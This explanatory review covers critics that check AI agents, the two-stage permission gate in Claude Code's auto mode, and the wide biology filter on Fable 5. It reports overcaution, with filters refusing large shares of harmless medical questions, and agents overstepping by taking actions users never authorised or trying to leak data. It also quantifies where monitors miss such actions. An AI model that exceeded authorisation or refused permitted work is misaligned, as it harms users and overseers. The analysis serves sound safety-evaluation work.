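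The checklist does the most harm when the first answer is usually wrong. In a financial analysis test, more than 70% of the replies to the four Flash models contained a helpful correction. The checklist led the models to defend their early guesses, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate fell from 74% to 42%.

Bui used simulated users, whose mistaken complaints were mostly brief and named no failing case. A reviewer model can write a detailed objection, like the one that changed 17 to 7. Bui's rule is to check such objections, but olympiad problems have no test suite to run. Nobody has yet tried the checklist on Tanveer's false rejections.

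## Critics that interrupt an agent at work

Tanveer's reviewers read finished solutions. An agent that searches the web or edits files may take dozens of steps, and a critic that waits until the end cannot save a run that went wrong early. Some developers therefore use critics that interrupt the agent partway through a task. Vasudev and colleagues tested one in February 2026. It predicted failure well, but on two of three benchmarks its interruptions never raised the success rate, and they eliminated more than half of one agent's successes.

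Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelling each step by whether the run succeeded. During a task, the critic estimates the probability of failure, and the system intervenes when the estimate exceeds 60%, up to three times per task. There are two methods of intervention, neither of which explains what is wrong. Rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. Append lets the action stand but adds a warning that it may lead to failure.

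The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the critic gives a random step from a failed run a higher risk than a random step from a successful run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, it does not show how often the critic raises a false alarm at the threshold in use.

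### Gains only where most runs fail

HotPotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has research tasks that need web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The table gives percentage success rates for the agent alone, then the range across four variants: rollback and append, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence.

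| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic | GAIA, alone | GAIA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant for MiniMax lowered its score by 25.5 points, while the best variant for GLM left its score unchanged. On GAIA, every variant lowered every agent's success rate, although the benchmark had only 30 tasks. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks on its own and still did worse with every variant, so a high failure rate does not guarantee that an agent will improve.

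On ALFWorld, where most attempts fail anyway, Qwen gained up to 2.8 points. The p-value is 0.014, apparently before correcting for testing four variants, which would raise it to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size. The other two agents' scores changed by at most 1.3 points in either direction.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a study of robot control, describes a robot that succeeded 124 times for every failure. A critic that turned 1% of those successes into failures would cause more failures than it fixed, even if it recovered every original failure.

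### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend that teams pilot a critic on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying it. The team runs the agent with and without the critic to estimate the failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d, and deploys the critic only if p is comfortably above the break-even point, d / (r + d).

In their own pilot, on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic. Rollback recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, which puts the break-even point at 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. Since 89% is higher, the critic should help:

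change in success rate = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

That is a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 the pilot measured. The two figures agree because the formula only rearranges the counts that produced the measured gain, so the match doesn't show that the formula can forecast. The rates fit 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which rollback recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. A forecast would have to be about other tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, rollback gained 2.1 points.

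The pilot's weak point is its estimate of the disruption rate, which rests on few successes. At a failure rate of 89%, one pass through 50 tasks yields about five successes. If the critic disrupts three of them, the estimated disruption rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%. With recovery fixed at 12%, the break-even failure rate could then be anywhere from 55% to 89%. Three passes narrow the disruption interval to roughly 30–80%, but even that is too narrow because the same tasks recur. If the critic had no net effect, a gap at least as large as 16 recoveries against 9 disruptions, in either direction, would still arise about 23% of the time.

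A 50-task pilot is much better at detecting severe harm than a small benefit. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would mean about 13 fewer successes, whereas a gain of 2.8 points would mean one or two more. A team could reasonably reject a critic after such a pilot, but it would need far more tasks to confirm a small benefit. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that the estimates do not carry over to other kinds of task.

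Starting both arms from the same point would remove some of the noise. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on ALFWorld up to a chosen step, then continued the run with and without an intervention that made the agent look at its surroundings again. A policy trained on these pairs intervened only when it predicted a benefit, and it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs. It never intervened in runs where the agent had received correct information. But the researchers had deliberately made observations outdated or missing in three-quarters of the runs, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

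### Why good prediction did not bring good outcomes

Vasudev and colleagues mostly blame how agents respond to interruptions. Without the critic, Qwen immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. With the critic, which interrupted it three times, it ended up answering in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. In another case, Qwen had identified which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but interruptions sent it searching until it ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% with the critic.

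Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption came in the first two steps, from interrupting an agent that would have finished correctly, so they advise against intervening early. When they allowed rollback only after step 5, Qwen scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, below the 57.0% it reached alone. A difference that small could be chance. On ALFWorld, the delay eliminated the gain.

A more detailed warning did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote a warning tailored to the task, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

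The critic may be more to blame than the paper concludes. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, it interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78 of them. Qwen had answered 58 of the 100 correctly on its own, so the critic interrupted it on at least 36 of those. Interrupting equally often but at random moments gave 49.0% success, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its usual threshold. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that interrupting does most of the harm, whatever triggers it. But the result also suggests that the critic's alarms were hardly better timed than random ones.

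A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still interrupt at the wrong time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten runs and another that it solved in one of ten. A score based only on which task the agent is attempting reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it cannot tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task. When the researchers compared runs of the same task, early predictors of failure reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations with recorded runs, stopping a run early became worthwhile at 0.84 to 0.93.

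Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on steps from only 21 tasks and did not report its AUROC within tasks. If it mainly recognised hard tasks, it would raise alarms where an interruption is least likely to succeed. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found this pattern in coding agents, where information from the run did not measurably improve predictions based on the task's difficulty and the model.

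A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, predicted no better than the small one. Its AUROC fell to 0.905 with the same training settings, and the best of four configurations reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data, which came from two benchmarks. Because the larger critic did not improve prediction, the comparison cannot show whether better prediction would lead to better outcomes.

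### The ceiling, and choosing among finished attempts

Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most that perfect prediction could achieve by counting only interventions on runs that had failed without them, which sets disruption to zero. They compared this with always choosing the better of two finished attempts. The table gives success rates on HotPotQA in per cent.

| Agent | Alone | Perfectly predicted interruptions | Perfect choice between two attempts |
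|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Perfect prediction would therefore add 4.0 to 7.7 points, which matches the 4–8 point ceiling in the paper's introduction. Its conclusion instead limits gains to 1–3 points even in favourable conditions, citing the same analysis. The only results near this range are the best gains on ALFWorld (2.8, 1.1 and 0.5 points), but the real critic achieved those, so they are not a ceiling. The ALFWorld pilot implies a much higher limit. Without disruptions, its gain would have been 0.89 × 0.12, or 10.7 points, more than twice what it measured. All these limits apply to blunt methods that give no information about the fault, and a method that recovered more failures would raise them.

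Always choosing the better of two attempts would raise success by 6.7 to 11.0 points, although the paper's text gives 11–17. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between one successful and one failed attempt, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Success rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 2.6 for Qwen, but there were too few cases to show whether the critic can pick the better attempt at all.

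Selection still has an advantage over interruption when the critic is poor. A selector that picks at random between two attempts doesn't change the expected success rate and wastes only the second attempt, whereas interrupting at random on 20% of steps lowered Qwen's success from 57.0% to 48.3%. But selection requires a task that the agent can safely do twice, and an agent that has already sent an email or made a payment cannot discard that attempt.

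### Larger gains when the critic gives advice

Later in 2026, two systems for coding agents gained far more from interruptions. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) built LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to detect signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating an action or submitting an untested fix. It calls a stronger model for advice on the next step only when it detects such a sign. LivePlan raised the success rates of three agents by 5.0 to 15.2 points on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

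Liu and colleagues also had the same advisers intervene every five steps, regardless of the rules. Each cell gives the number of SWE-bench Pro tasks recovered, then the number disrupted.

| Agent | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35 / 16 | 33 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 / 11 | 38 / 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 / 17 | 21 / 7 |

The rules prevented most disruptions while losing very few recoveries. Some of these changes are due to chance, however. The paper's figures imply that when DeepSeek ran unassisted a second time, it failed about 13 of the 57 tasks it had solved unassisted the first time. The 16 disruptions under regular advice are therefore close to what we would expect from repeating the run without advice, and LivePlan's two are surprisingly few. On tasks where two unassisted runs agreed, LivePlan's gains shrank from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 points to 7.2,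 9.9 and 3.4. But leaving out the unstable tasks may also have removed some where advice helps most.

LivePlan also helped an agent that usually succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised MiniMax-M2.5's success rate from 74.2% to 79.2%, with 28 recoveries and 7 disruptions. At those recovery and disruption rates, LivePlan would help overall if the agent failed more than about 8% of tasks without it. The earlier MiniMax-M2.1 had a lower success rate on HotPotQA, yet lost at least 25 points there.

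The other system, described by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Cadence*, has a critic model inspect the run every few steps, and less often while the work is going well. The critic can add advice, or block the next step and request a different one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the critic, the success rate of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.0% to 42.3% on 300 tasks. For an agent using the stronger GPT-5-mini, the rate rose only from 48.3% to 53.0%.

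In both studies, the critic was a stronger model that could tell the agent which code to change, so part of the gain may come from the critic solving the problem itself. Neither paper compares the system with the critic working alone. Wang and colleagues also traced 284 remaining failures. They attributed 164 to the critic, mostly because it misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and 120 to the agent, mostly because it carried out good advice incompletely.

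Even a strong model can lower an agent's success rate when used as a critic. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the effect of restarting agents where a judge reports an error. Restarting at the best point would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, but following GPT-6.1 Sol's reports would lower it by 4 percentage points and following GPT-6 Astra's by 7. The newest judges would also have restarted eight of ten runs that were going to succeed.

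## A second check on what the first check flagged

A team whose critic raises too many false alarms can add a second check that reviews only the work the first one rejected and can release it. This reduces false rejections, but it also lets through some of the flawed work that the first check caught. If either check can veto a piece of work, though, the second adds its own false rejections to those of the first.

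### Veto or release

Suppose the first check catches a share H₁ of flawed items and rejects a share F₁ of good ones, and the second has rates H₂ and F₂. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes the same mistake by the other no more likely, the combined rates are:

either check can veto: catch rate = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂); false-rejection rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

second check can release: catch rate = H₁ × H₂; false-rejection rate = F₁ × F₂

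The shop's moderate critic catches 90% of flawed drafts and rejects 20% of good ones. If two such critics can each veto a draft, they catch 99% of flawed drafts but reject 36% of good ones, and five would reject 67% of good ones. If the second critic can instead release drafts the first rejected, the pair catches 81% of flawed drafts and rejects 4% of good ones.

On the shop's 1,000 drafts, a second critic that can veto drafts the first accepted prevents 9 of the first critic's 10 misses but adds 144 false rejections to its 180. If the second critic can instead release drafts the first rejected, it prevents 144 of the original 180 false rejections but adds 9 misses. The veto is therefore better only if a miss does more than 16 times as much harm as a false rejection. Release also takes less compute, because the second critic reads the 270 rejected drafts instead of the 730 accepted ones.

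Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed the same choice for organisations that approve projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two bureaus in turn. In a polyarchy, a second firm can still approve a project that the first turned down. If each bureau or firm accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is larger by 2p(1 − p). This holds for good and bad projects alike, so the polyarchy rejects fewer good projects but accepts more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz also showed that the polyarchy performs better relative to the hierarchy as good projects become more common. Nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless, so this result favours a gate in which a second check can release what the first flagged.

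The rule for combining checks can matter more than the checks themselves. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, compared three rules on identical lookups in three databases. Flagging a citation if any database lacked it caught 83.5% of faulty citations but also flagged 72.9% of sound ones. A majority rule cut those rates to 41.7% and 20.1%, and a unanimous rule cut them to 25.1% and 4.9%. Pairing the unanimous rule with a search for details that contradicted the citation worked better overall than any of the three rules alone, catching 82.0% of faulty citations and flagging 5.1% of sound ones.

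Some teams have good reason to prefer vetoes. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) let any member of a panel of up to six models veto an AI-written database query. They reasoned that a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, whereas a rejected one just goes to a person for review.

### Checks that share their mistakes

A second check adds less than the formulas suggest if both checks tend to go wrong on the same items. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended Sah and Stiglitz's model to cover such shared errors. They collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 language models on four tasks, including code review and fact-checking, and estimated the correlation between the hidden scores that lead each model to approve or reject. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different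 families, and its median was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model.

The table shows this kind of model applied to two of the shop's moderate critics. Each cell gives the number of flawed drafts missed, then the number of good drafts rejected.

| Arrangement | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 10 / 180 | 10 / 180 | 10 / 180 |
| Either of two can veto | 1 / 324 | 4 / 271 | 10 / 180 |
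| Second can release | 19 / 36 | 16 / 89 | 10 / 180 |

At a correlation of 0.6 between the critics, letting the second critic release what the first flagged prevents 91 false rejections instead of 144, and if the critics always agree, it prevents none.

Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right on 91–93% of items. The three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of strong ones made its errors more independent, but a majority vote of the three strong judges was still more accurate (93.3%, against 91.5% for the mixed panel).

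In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models label how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Vetoes can't catch these errors, because no judge flags them.

### The two stages of auto mode

The permission gate in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a yes-or-no output for each command without reasoning. Only flagged commands go to the second stage, where the same model gets the same input but reasons before deciding whether to allow them. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full pipeline.

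| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 real actions were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 and the second released about 810 of them, or 95%. The second stage also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had rightly flagged, and 4% of the attempted leaks. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

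So the second stage works quite differently from the first, even though it uses the same model and input. This is probably because it reasons before giving a verdict, which also seemed to help GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's alternative prompts for code review.

The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The 11% release rate comes from five or six actions out of about 49, and the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The second stage can only release commands, so it cannot lower the number of misses, whatever the true rates are. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous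 actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. The company tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how rare dangerous actions are. It would prevent about 780 wrong blocks for each miss it added if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and about 77 if one in 100 were. A wrong block usually only makes the agent retry, but the blocks add up because auto mode stops and calls in the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. On average, an agent would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

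These rates also depend heavily on the kind of request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test that used deliberately underspecified requests, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions overall. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first check is a sandbox, a fixed boundary around what the agent may do without approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to cross the boundary, and a reviewing model approved 713 of them. In a separate test, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, so it cannot catch harm done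 there.

### Human approvers and the classifier

Anthropic's engineers wrote in March 2026 that auto mode is much safer than running with no checks but arguably worse than careful manual approval. But few users seem to approve carefully. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

For the same announcement, the company commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

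Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so giving both a veto would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, and a human veto would have added even less than if their errors had been independent.

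The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also reports only catch rates from this study, so it is unclear how many harmless commands either side would have rejected.

Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the gap may come from differences between the users or their tasks.

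### A critic that rereads only positive labels

Release also suits tasks where a first model searches a large body of text and finds too much. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, studied text coding, in which social scientists label passages by theme. GPT-4o read 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, evaluated projects. For each of six themes, it decided whether each email used that theme to judge a project, and gave a reason.

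One of the researchers then checked 60 positive labels for each theme. Between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the theme (the paper's summary gives the upper figure as 54%). For the four themes with the most errors, GPT-4o reviewed each positive label and the original reason for it, and withdrew the label if no part of the reason held up. The counts below are recalculated from the paper's rates.

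| Theme | Wrong labels among 60 | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 of 28 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 21 | 2 of 32 |
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 of 44 |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 of 48 |

The critic removed 67 of 88 wrong labels (76%) and 12 of 152 correct ones (8%). This raised the share of correct labels from 63% to 87%. These figures may overstate how well the critic works, because the researchers used the same audit to design its instructions and to test it.

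The paper's results for the whole process look too good for the rarest themes. The paper measures them with F1, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of relevant passages found. For mentor engagement, F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79. Those scores imply that correctly labelled passages rose from about 2.4% to 2.9% of the total. That is impossible, because the critic can only remove labels. The estimate comes from a random sample of 150 passages, of which only about six contained the theme. Applying the audit's removal rates to the first-stage score gives an F1 of about 0.59, a much smaller gain.

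Adding a critic can also work less well than improving the first stage. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues used the small model Llama 3.2 to extract relations between genes, drugs and diseases from 75 abstracts. A critic reduced the number of false relations from 1,089 to 452, but the share of true relations found fell from 9.0% to 6.2%. With one worked example in the first prompt and no critic, the model produced 395 false relations and found 9.4% of the true ones.

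A second check can avoid dismissing correct flags if it requires firmer evidence before clearing any. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) covers 200 warnings from automatic bug detectors, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. Language models that judged the warnings on their own dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs. In the paper's own system, the model supports a program analysis but does not make the decision. With GPT-5.5, this system cleared 102 false alarms and dismissed no real bugs, although with only 40 bugs in the sample, its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%.

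The models that decided alone were 2.0 to 5.5 points more accurate because they cleared 15 to 29 more false alarms. A team choosing by accuracy would have picked the version that lost more than a quarter of the bugs.

### What an audit of positives cannot find

Checking only what the first stage flagged is efficient when true cases are rare. In the text-coding study, about 15% of labels were positive, so the critic had far less to check. But neither the critic nor an audit of its work can find relevant passages that the first stage missed. Suppose the first stage labels 150 of 1,000 passages as positive and 100 of those labels are right. An audit of the 150 gives the same result whether the other 850 include 100 relevant passages or none.

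Misses of this kind probably occurred. Judging by its reported first-stage score for mentor engagement, GPT-4o overlooked about 40% of the relevant passages, though this is a rough estimate because so few passages contained the theme. On an earlier test set with more positive cases, it overlooked only 12%.

A review of the commands that auto mode blocks would also miss the dangerous ones that the first stage let through. Anthropic could count those only because people had identified dangerous actions independently of the classifier.

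Dunivin and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the negative labels too. If the sample contains many misses, the critic can reread the negatives and add a label wherever it finds a valid reason. The sample has to be fairly large to rule out a problem. If a researcher checks 60 of the 850 unlabelled passages and finds no misses, the true miss rate among them could still be nearly 5%, or about 40 overlooked passages, compared with the 100 the first stage found.

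## Safety filters that block harmless biology questions

For biology questions, Anthropic made the opposite choice from the one it made in Claude Code's auto mode, where it accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer wrong blocks. When it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026, it set the safety filter to catch almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, explains that the company knew this would block many harmless requests but judged that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

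The filter consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside Fable 5 and can stop it from responding. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question would not.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it began blocking more because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic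 had not trained it for the task.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Most safety filters either let a model answer or make it refuse. Fable 5 has a third outcome, fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and for biology it is now Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of its apps see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who reach Fable 5 through the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal unless they set up fallback.

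Fallback makes a false rejection less harmful, because a harmless user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which the filter triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss in quality. By the expected-cost formula, less harm from false rejections also justifies a stricter filter. But a malicious user may get an answer too, so the protection depends on the weaker model's own safeguards and on whether it lacks the dangerous ability.

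Users also need to know when a fallback happens. At launch, Fable 5 quietly weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by users, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few false rejections. Anthropic apologised and made these fallbacks visible too. Hiding them would also have made the error rate harder to check, since users cannot report a false rejection they never see.

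### How a low overall rate can hide a high one

According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback. That figure averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Suppose 30 of 1,000 sessions concern biology, and the filter triggers a fallback in all 30 and in 15 of the other 970. The overall rate would be only 4.5%, even though every biology session was affected. The overall rate also includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false-rejection rate.

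*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports independent tests of Fable 5 by the model-testing company Vals AI. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8's fallback answers to refused questions included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The lost points came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. Users with fallback switched on would still have received good answers to most of the refused questions.

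In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran eight medical benchmarks through the API without fallback, before Anthropic loosened the filter.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Interpret images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
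| PubMedQA | Answer from a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Interpret X-rays and other scans | 429 | 0% |

The other six benchmarks account for all 1,945 refusals the paper reports, which leaves none for the benchmark in the last row. However, the paper's summary gives 8.0% as the lowest rate. The three other models tested, including Opus 4.8, refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks.

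Difficulty does not explain the refusals, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. The refusals clustered in basic-science questions, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. The paper's figures imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the MedQA questions from the exam's basic-science stage but only about 3% of the rest. The filter would therefore have blocked a medical student's questions much more often than a doctor's questions about a patient, unless the patient had a rare disease.

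Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallback in their tests, probably because they had not switched it on. They take its absence as evidence against Anthropic's description of fallback. With fallback on, their RareBench questions would have gone to Opus 4.8, which refused none of them and ranked the right disease first in 27.4% of cases.

Press reports agree that the filter caught a lot of harmless traffic, but they do not measure how much. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* refers to "a flood of false positives", and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions.

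### What Anthropic changed after launch

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

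If the new classifier lets through only harmless requests, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were false rejections. But the company gives no catch rate for either version, saying only that the new one still "generally" triggers on harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. The company also says that the boundary has moved (a change in criterion, in signal detection terms) and that the classifier is now better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones (a gain in sensitivity). The fall in fallbacks alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

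The 85% also has two meanings. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower version is weak evidence about professional researchers. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request lies outside the topics it means to restrict, so it does not count blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question as an error. By the definition used for the other critics here, that block is a false rejection.

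Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that many biology queries still go to a less capable model, but gives no rate. Life scientists can apply to a verification programme for looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations are offered a version of the model for biology research. In September, the equivalent version was still limited to a set of US organisations.

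### The argument from unequal costs

Anthropic gives several reasons for such a broad filter. Its own tests indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help that is not available elsewhere. As evidence that such actors exist, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Skilled actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only openly dangerous questions would miss them. A miss could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false rejection usually means a somewhat weaker answer. A more precise filter would have taken weeks or months to build, and no one could have used the model in the meantime. If these reasons hold, it was better to launch with almost all biology blocked and narrow the filter later.

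This is the logic of Nesse's smoke alarm, which can apply even when misuse is rare, but using it requires some idea of how rare. Suppose the launch filter sent a million biology requests to the weaker model, and the August version would have sent 150,000. If the August version missed one more dangerous request, the launch filter was the better choice only if that miss did more harm than 850,000 false rejections. If each false rejection wasted ten minutes, the total would be about 70 years of full-time work. A miss that led directly to a deadly epidemic would be far worse. But if each miss had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected loss would be one life, and the choice would be close.

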